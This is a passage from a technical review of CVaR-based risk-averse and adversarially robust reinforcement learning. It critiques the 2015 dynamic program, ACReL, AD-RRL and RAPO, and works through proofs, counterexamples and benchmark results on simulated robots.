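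The method can also serve every alpha, although Godbout and Durand describe it as limited to one at a time. The smallest average shortfall for each threshold doesn't depend on alpha, which enters only in the final choice of z. In the same game, the smallest average shortfalls for thresholds of 4, 12, 14 and 22 are 0, 3, 4 and 11. These four numbers are enough to calculate the best CVaR, which is 4 at alpha = 1/4, 6 at alpha = 1/2, 8.67 at alpha = 3/4 and 11 at alpha = 1. If a table covering all thresholds is feasible to compute, it works for every alpha, and only the agent's starting threshold changes.

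### Needless caution after good luck

The 2015 method has another defect, even when it computes CVaR correctly. The worst attack often gives some histories probability zero, usually those that begin well. The level there is y · 0 = 0, so the adversary's likelihood ratio is unlimited from then on. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, point out that an agent that has been lucky then plans for the worst possible outcome for the rest of the episode.

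This caution does not improve CVaR. If the worst attack on a policy gives a history zero probability, no episode that continues from that history can end below VaR, because the adversary would have made such an episode more likely. Rigter and colleagues prove that the agent can switch from that point to any plan that is certain to end at or above VaR without changing the optimal CVaR. Many plans may meet this condition, and their average returns may be very different.

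Their repair picks the one with the highest mean. In such a history, the agent may take an action only if the reward collected so far, plus the worst that can follow the action, is at least VaR. It maximises the mean among the permitted actions. The agent has to track the reward collected so far, which brings back some of the burden that the risk level was meant to avoid. The repair also needs VaR, which they estimate by simulating the original policy many times.

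One of their tests models a shop that orders stock for ten periods under uncertain demand. The table shows their costs converted to profits, measured over 20,000 simulated runs of each policy.

| Policy | Mean profit | Mean profit in the worst 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 164 | −16 |
| 2015 method, alpha = 0.02 | 114 | 14 |
| 2015 method with the repair | 150 | 13 |

The repair recovers about 36 of the 50 points of average profit lost to caution, and the difference in the worst 2% is within sampling error. In a betting game at alpha = 0.2, the 2015 policy stopped betting once it had won a jackpot, because its level was then zero. The repaired policy kept betting with money it could afford to lose and finished with 24 units on average instead of 17. The gain was smaller for a car crossing Los Angeles at alpha = 0.02, where the mean journey fell only from 167 to 164 minutes,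 compared with 120 for the policy with the best average. The repair added 5% to 30% to the computing time in three of the four tests, and 150% in the shop.

Rigter and colleagues wrote before the refutation and assumed the 2015 method was optimal, so their claim to attain the best possible CVaR no longer holds. Part of the repair is still valid, because the threshold formula shows that replacing the end of an episode with one that is certain to reach VaR can't lower the CVaR of any policy, optimal or not. But if the program has computed the worst attack incorrectly, a history it marks as harmless may still lead below VaR, and the agent may have no action that passes the test.

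### What a safety case can still claim

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can't use the value that the 2015 method, or a method derived from it, computes for a policy as a guaranteed return, because that value may be higher than the policy's CVaR. In the example with the even bet, the computed value is 100 but the actual CVaR is 0.

The grid approximation errs in the same direction. By Chow and colleagues' inequality, their interpolated value is at or below the lowest achievable cost, so in terms of returns it is at or above the highest achievable CVaR. They call it a "conservative estimate", but it is optimistic for someone who needs a lower bound on performance.

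The robustness guarantee still holds, because it applies to the CVaR of any fixed policy, optimal or not. Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues, which links CVaR to errors in the transition probabilities, is also unaffected. Anyone writing the safety case therefore has to compute the CVaR of the finished policy separately. They can simulate the policy and apply a finite-sample bound such as Pariente and Indelman's.

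The decomposition also works for fixed policies, as long as the agent's level is kept separate from the adversary's. The agent chooses its actions using the level that the program planned for it, which is part of its memory. The adversary's level depends on the attack being examined. In the even-bet game, the agent's level in A is 0.5, so it passes, and the adversary's level can be 1, which gives the correct CVaR of 0. The 2015 equation uses one number for both levels, so it lets the agent react to attacks it can't see.

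The original computed value is still useful as an upper bound, because it is never below the best achievable CVaR. If a policy's separately evaluated CVaR is close to this bound, the policy must be nearly optimal. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the policy may still be optimal. For example, the even bet has a CVaR of 50 and an upper bound of 100, but no policy does better.

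## Do trained adversaries stay within the bound, and do they make policies more robust?

Dynamic programming needs a table of states, so for tasks with continuous states, such as robot walking, designers train neural networks, often one for the agent and one for the adversary. A trained adversary stays inside the CVaR envelope only if its designer enforces the cap on the likelihood ratio. ACReL enforces this cap exactly, but its inventors tested it only on a small grid. A newer method, AD-RRL, generates difficult episodes with a diffusion model. Its proof that the ratio stays below 1/alpha contains an error, and the method satisfies the looser KL limit of EVaR instead. Its policies performed well when the physics of simulated robots changed, but those tests don't check the CVaR guarantee.

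### Forces, ensembles and constraints

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced RARL, uses CVaR to motivate its method. Its adversary is a learning program that pushes the simulated robot at points chosen in advance. The paper argues that because the program learns to lower the robot's reward, it ends up producing episodes from the low-reward end of the distribution. The adversary has to keep learning, since the robot could otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes. The designer also has to limit the forces, because very large ones make training unstable.

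Godbout and colleagues point out that a limit on force doesn't correspond to any alpha. A steady push added to normally distributed gusts is outside the CVaR envelope at every alpha, like the stronger wind in the earlier example. Its KL divergence grows with episode length, so the force limit doesn't correspond to any fixed EVaR level either.

EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) uses many simulators with different physical parameters and trains the policy on the worst fraction of the resulting episodes. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, describe its objective as similar to CVaR. If a simulator is picked at random for every episode, the nominal model P is the mixture of all the simulators, and keeping the worst alpha fraction of episodes is the most damaging attack in the envelope around that mixture. EPOpt's fraction is therefore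 the envelope's alpha, whereas RARL's force limit has no such interpretation. However, EPOpt doesn't protect the policy against parameters outside the range the designer chose.

CVaR-PPO has no adversary. It adds a constraint on CVaR to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each policy update small. By the dual formula, a policy that meets the constraint also keeps its average return above the constraint's threshold under every attack in the envelope.

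### An adversary with an enforced budget

ACReL uses the whole-episode budget of Chow and colleagues in a game between two neural networks, an agent and an adversary. At each step, the agent observes its state and picks an action. The adversary then receives the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget, and outputs a factor to multiply each probability by. The simulator draws the next state from the altered probabilities. The agent receives the reward and the adversary receives its negative. The program then divides the budget by the factor for the state that occurred. A starting budget of η corresponds to alpha = 1/η.

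A neural network's raw outputs needn't respect the budget, so Godbout and colleagues correct them in two stages. The program first rescales the factors so that the altered probabilities add up to 1. If the largest factor, δ*, is still above the remaining budget η, the program moves every factor towards 1 by the same proportion:

new δ = 1 + (δ − 1) · (η − 1)/(δ* − 1)

On the slippery bridge, suppose the network's output would raise the chance of a slip from 5% to 50%, a factor of 10, when the budget is 5. The rule multiplies each factor's distance from 1 by 4/9. The factor for a slip becomes 5, so the chance of a slip is 25% and the chance of a safe move is 75%. The adversary can't exceed the cap, however well or badly it has learned, but it can still be much weaker than the cap allows.

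Both players try to maximise their own average reward, so a designer can train each with a standard algorithm. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Godbout and colleagues prove that the agent's equilibrium policy has the highest achievable CVaR. For approximate equilibria, they prove that if no permitted adversary can push the agent more than ε below the equilibrium value, the agent's CVaR is within ε of the optimum.

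The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a policy's average return against the strongest permitted adversary is its CVaR. In practice, it is hard to tell how close training came to an equilibrium. A designer sees only the return against the trained adversary, and if that adversary is weak, the policy's CVaR looks higher than it is.

### What the equilibrium result assumes

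The result requires networks flexible enough to represent the best agent and the best adversary. It also applies only to agents that act on the current state, although the policy with the highest CVaR may depend on earlier events. Godbout and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and argue that policies that use only the current state usually do well in practice.

Their proof that training converges needs a stronger assumption, that the reward function and all transition functions are smooth and convex. They concede that convexity is very restrictive but note that other researchers assume it too and that training often works without it. The lemma built on this assumption also has its signs reversed. In the lemma, the average return is convex in the agent's policy and concave in the adversary's, but the minimax theorem requires the opposite because the agent maximises the return and the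 adversary minimises it.

As shown earlier, an adversary that changes only the transitions, like ACReL's, may be unable to lower a randomising agent's average return to its CVaR. This gap leads to the wrong policy in the first counterexample of Hau and colleagues. The game starts in state A or B with equal probability, and alpha is 0.5. State B gives 10 points. In state A, the agent can pass for 0 points or gamble, which loses 50 points with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

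Suppose the agent gambles one time in ten. An adversary with a budget of 2 can raise the probability of A to some number q and use the rest of its budget on the gamble. For any q between 0.4 and 1, the average return is

(1 − q) · 10 + 0.1 · (100q − 60) = 4

The average is higher for smaller q, so 4 is the worst case in this game. Gambling more or less often lowers the worst-case average, so this is the agent's equilibrium policy. But the worst half of its returns includes the 2% of episodes in which the agent gambles and loses, which gives the policy a CVaR of −1.4. Always passing has a CVaR of 0, so the equilibrium policy is worse on the measure that the game is supposed to optimise.

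### The lava grid

Godbout and colleagues tested ACReL on a small grid with a patch of lava between the start and the goal. Each step costs 0.035 points, reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into the lava loses 1. An episode lasts at most 40 steps. With probability 0.1, the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one, so walking along the edge of the lava is quick but dangerous.

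They trained agents at alpha = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, which correspond to budgets of 1, 25 and 100. Each setting had ten runs of 5 million steps with different random seeds, and they updated the adversary twice for each update of the agent. Early attempts failed because the adversary received the probabilities of all next states, nearly all of which were zero. In the final version, it received seven numbers: the agent's two coordinates, the remaining budget and the probability of each of the four moves being carried out.

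The agents kept further from the lava as alpha fell. At alpha = 0.04, ACReL's paths were closer to the reference path than those of IQN-CVaR, which learns the whole distribution of returns and acts on its lower tail. At the other two levels, including alpha = 1, both methods were slightly too cautious. The adversary can't change anything at alpha = 1 because its budget is 1, so ACReL's extra caution there must come from the training itself.

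The reference paths are less reliable than they seemed. Godbout and colleagues computed them with a version of the 2015 dynamic program and presented them as the true optimum. At least a year later, Hau and colleagues showed that this program can return the wrong policy. The paths may well be right on such a simple grid, but ACReL's agreement with them doesn't prove that it found the best CVaR.

Training was also unstable. Some agents walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out, which loses them 1.4 points. The table shows how many of the ten runs ended this way.

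| Method | alpha = 1 | alpha = 0.04 | alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With ten runs per cell, only the difference at alpha = 0.01 after 5 million steps is too large to put down to chance, and it shrinks when IQN-CVaR trains for longer. The counts also leave out a second bad outcome, in which some agents learned to jump straight into the lava because this loses only 1.07 points and so scores better than waiting at the wall. Godbout and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to exploration, since an agent that sees only its own coordinates must first find the goal by chance. The two failures at alpha = 1 support this explanation, because the adversary had no power in those runs.

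The trained adversaries behaved much as the theory predicts. Across 300,000 recorded episodes for each policy, they were most active at the start, where the agent stands close to the lava. In safer parts of the grid, they often reduced the chance of a random move below its normal 10%. This restored some of their budget, which they could use when the agent approached the lava again near the goal. In some episodes, the adversary used its whole budget at the start without success, and the agent then continued undisturbed.

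ACReL's adversary thus stays within the bound, and its agents are visibly more cautious. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents are more robust, because it didn't test them on a grid with different dynamics from the one they trained on.

### An adversary made from a diffusion model

ACReL requires a simulator whose transition probabilities the adversary can read and change. AD-RRL, the method of Foffano and colleagues, learns its own model of the task instead. Training repeats four steps:

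1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store what happens.
2. Train a diffusion model on the stored data, along with a second network that predicts the total reward of a generated sequence.
3. Generate new sequences, steering them towards low predicted reward.
4. Improve the policy on the generated sequences with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over N steps. At each step, it computes a mean from the current noisy sequence and draws the next, slightly cleaner sequence from a normal distribution around that mean. AD-RRL shifts the mean before each draw in the direction that lowers the predicted reward fastest. This guidance changes only the states, for example by making the robot stumble, while the actions still follow the current policy.

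In theory, the guidance should favour sequences in the worst alpha fraction. The cutoff for that fraction is unknown during training, so Foffano and colleagues use a smooth weight instead, exp(−c · return), where c sets the strength of the guidance. The worst attack under a KL limit has the same exponential form, so this substitution already makes the adversary resemble EVaR's.

### Does the ratio stay below 1/alpha?

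Foffano and colleagues derive the guidance strength from alpha. They split the cap of 1/alpha into N factors η_i, one for each step, and try to keep each step's likelihood ratio below its factor.

The calculation is easier in units of the step's standard deviation. Let a be the distance by which the guidance shifts the mean, and let x be the distance of the actual draw from the original mean in the same direction. The likelihood ratio of the step is the density of a normal distribution with mean a divided by that of one with mean 0:

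ξ_i = exp(a · x − a²/2)

The printed proof looks for the largest possible value of this ratio and evaluates it at the shifted mean, x = a. There the exponent is a² − a²/2 = a²/2. Setting the ratio equal to η_i gives the strength that AD-RRL uses:

a = √(2 · log η_i)

But the ratio can exceed its value at x = a. Its exponent is linear in x, so the ratio grows without limit as the draw moves further in the harmful direction. At x = 2a, the exponent is 2a² − a²/2 = 3a²/2, three times its value at x = a, so the ratio is η_i cubed. The guided draws are centred on x = a, so half of them have ratios above η_i.

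The same argument applies to the whole sequence of N steps, which is one denoising path. Suppose every step has the same share, as in the implementation, so that a² = 2 · log(1/alpha)/N. Under guidance, each x is a plus a standard normal random number e_i. The logarithm of the ratio for the path is then

Σ (a · x_i − a²/2) = N · a²/2 + a · Σ e_i = log(1/alpha) + a · Σ e_i

The last term is normal with mean 0 and variance N · a², which equals 2 · log(1/alpha). Half of all guided paths therefore have a ratio above 1/alpha. At alpha = 0.05, where the cap should be 20, one path in twenty has a ratio above about 1,100. More denoising steps don't help, because the number of steps cancels out.

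The average of this logarithm is the path's KL divergence, and it equals log(1/alpha), so the chosen strength fixes the quantity that EVaR limits. The policy trains on the final sequences, and several paths can lead to the same one. Merging paths averages their ratios, which cannot raise the KL divergence, so the final sequences also satisfy the EVaR limit. Merging may also bring some ratios back below 1/alpha, but not in general.

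In the simplest counterexample, a single denoising step generates a return with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At alpha = 0.05, the guidance shifts the mean to −2.45, which equals the EVaR of the nominal return. This is below the CVaR of −2.06, so the adversary lowers the mean return more than the CVaR envelope allows. About 21% of the generated returns are still above the 5% quantile of −1.64, outside the worst 5% of nominal returns.

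The paper also sets a second upper limit on the guidance, meant to keep the generated states within a bounded region. This limit can weaken the attack but doesn't repair the proof, because the ratio within such a region is largest at the edge, not at the shifted mean. The second version of the paper contains the same argument.

A designer who needs the exact cap could enforce it by discarding paths. For alpha = 0.05, the program would use the guidance strength for alpha = 0.1 and discard every path with a ratio above 10. Discarding these paths, which make up half of the total, doubles the probability of each remaining path, so the remaining ratios are at most 20. This takes about twice as much computing for each path kept.

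Even a correct cap wouldn't give the static CVaR guarantee, because each generated sequence starts from a state in the stored data, lasts only ten steps and has its own budget. Over a 1,000-step episode, an adversary of this kind renews its budget 100 times. The guidance also uses only the reward within those ten steps, so a disturbance that makes the robot fall on the fifteenth step may look harmless.

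### Results on simulated robots

Foffano and colleagues tested AD-RRL on five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper (a one-legged robot), HalfCheetah and Walker (two-legged robots that run or walk), Reacher (an arm that moves to a target) and InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart). All agents trained for 1.5 million steps. Some trained with randomised or deliberately adverse physics, and the rest trained under fixed default conditions.

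Besides CVaR-PPO and ordinary PPO, the comparison includes TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO, and DR-PPO, which trains PPO while randomly varying features such as mass and friction. M2TD3 trains against the worst physical parameters within a given range. PolyGRAD is the diffusion method to which AD-RRL adds an adversary. The table gives the mean return under the default physics, plus or minus one standard error.

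| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −3.97 ± 0.13 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.48 ± 0.13 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.28 ± 5.75 | 635 ± 192 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | −6.06 ± 0.32 | 980 ± 20 |
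| DR-PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.80 ± 1.44 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.17 ± 0.57 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| TRPO | 3,270 ± 273 | 2,015 ± 540 | 3,091 ± 268 | −6.22 ± 0.85 | 961 ± 39 |

AD-RRL has the best mean, or ties for it, on four of the five tasks. It beats CVaR-PPO on all of them, but so does PolyGRAD, which has no adversary, so most of AD-RRL's lead over CVaR-PPO may come from the diffusion model. The comparison with PolyGRAD isolates the adversary's effect better, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker there. The gain is nearly three standard errors on Reacher, less than two on Walker, and well within the noise on HalfCheetah. The results do suggest that training on difficult sequences didn't reduce average return much.

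Foffano and colleagues tested robustness by changing one physical feature at a time after training. They varied mass, friction and gravity for Hopper and HalfCheetah, mass and friction for Walker, motor strength for Reacher, and gravity and the masses of the cart and pole for InvertedPendulum. AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most of these tests. On Hopper, PolyGRAD was slightly better under the default physics but lost more performance when the physics changed, as one would expect if the adversary adds robustness. On Reacher, the methods performed similarly. PPO and TRPO were also surprisingly stable, which the researchers attribute to well-tuned software.

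AD-RRL's returns fell under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart under the pendulum, and most of the other methods failed under those changes too. The researchers suspect that the adversary rarely generates such conditions because its sequences remain plausible under the original physics.

A further experiment doubled the training steps for the methods without a learned model. AD-RRL still matched or beat them on average, but M2TD3 overtook it on Walker when the physics changed. Some other methods became less robust with more training, which Foffano and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the default physics.

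The methods also differ greatly in computing time for the same number of steps. AD-RRL needed 3 days and 20 hours per task on a powerful graphics processor, and PolyGRAD needed 2 days and 14 hours. PPO and CVaR-PPO took about half an hour on a laptop, so they used far less computation even with twice the steps. A designer with a fast simulator could use the time saved to run many more episodes or cover a wider range of physical conditions.

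### Comparisons from 2026

Kim and Sreenath compared RARL, EPOpt, PPO, randomised physics and their own method, RAPO. RAPO limits the KL divergence at every step, so its adversary's budget renews each time. It samples several possible next states and gives more weight to the bad ones, adjusting the weights until their KL divergence meets the limit. It also samples from a set of simulators with different physical parameters, more often picking those in which the current policy does badly, again under a KL limit.

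Each simulator is deterministic, so the possible next states differ only because the simulators do. These differences give the adversary next states to reweight, and they let RAPO represent a wrong mass or friction coefficient that a single deterministic simulator would exclude. Kim and Sreenath's claim that the guarantee extends beyond the simulators they sampled is too strong for a finite collection, because the adversary cannot reach a next state that has probability zero under every simulator, whatever the KL limit.

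The main test of RAPO multiplied a walking robot's mass, inertia, friction or motor strength by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Within 20% of the default values, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside that range, PPO's performance collapsed, and training with randomised physics only slowed the decline. RARL was unstable and EPOpt was overly cautious, while RAPO's performance fell only slightly. Removing either of RAPO's two mechanisms made the policy less robust, and removing both had the largest effect, so the collection of simulators alone doesn't explain the result.

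A second test used a simulated drone that carries a load on a flexible cable along a curved path. The familiar conditions had loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The harder conditions doubled both maximums and the range of random forces.

| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, harder conditions | Crashes, harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
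| PPO with randomised physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

EPOpt showed the trade-off expected from a CVaR objective. It had the largest error under familiar conditions, but under harder ones it tracked the path better than PPO and crashed less often. Simple randomisation did about as well as EPOpt under the harder conditions and lost much less accuracy under the familiar ones. On this task, focusing training on the worst episodes had no clear benefit over training on all of them.

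The crash rates are rough estimates. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% aren't possible with 20 episodes, so the figures presumably average several training runs. If RAPO's crash rate of zero comes from only 20 episodes, a true rate of up to 14% would still be compatible with it. The tracking errors leave out crashed episodes, which makes the methods that crash most look better. Kim and Sreenath also ran all the tests on their own method, RAPO, and didn't include ACReL or AD-RRL.

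### What would test the guarantee itself?

Tests with changed physics, such as a heavier body, give designers direct evidence of whether a policy is robust to those changes, whatever the theory behind its training. Passing them isn't evidence for the CVaR guarantee, for two reasons. In a deterministic simulator, a different mass lies outside the envelope at every alpha, so the guarantee doesn't predict how the policy will perform. The guarantee also concerns the worst permitted attack, while a test tries only a few changes chosen in advance.

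AD-RRL's adversary satisfies a different limit from the one in its theory. The paper's lists of training settings include sequence length and learning rates but not alpha, and its experiments don't compare different alphas. They therefore can't show whether a smaller alpha makes the policies more robust, which would be the most direct sign that the risk envelope, and not just exposure to difficult data, causes the improvement.

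An attack that adapts to the finished policy is a harder test than a fixed list of changes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses such an attack to evaluate RACER, a risk-sensitive successor to RARL. After training, the researchers freeze the agent and train a new adversary against it, on four MuJoCo tasks with five random seeds each. This prevents an agent from scoring well merely because its training adversary was weak. The researchers don't report this test for SAC, a standard algorithm without an adversary, on the grounds that it has no adversarial agent. But a new adversary could also attack a frozen SAC policy, and without that comparison the test can't show how much adversarial training helps.

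A designer can evaluate the CVaR guarantee without training an attacker, by estimating the finished policy's CVaR from episodes in the unchanged simulator. If AD-RRL has a higher CVaR there than PolyGRAD, its adversary has improved the quantity that the theory is about. The mean returns in the table above can't show whether it has, because two policies with the same mean can have very different worst episodes.

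A trained attacker is still useful for checking the adversary used in training. Under ACReL's rule for enforcing the budget, no attack can push a deterministic policy's average return below its CVaR. If the average return under attack is close to the CVaR, the adversary has learned to use its budget well. If it is far above the CVaR, the agent has been training against a weaker opponent than alpha implies.
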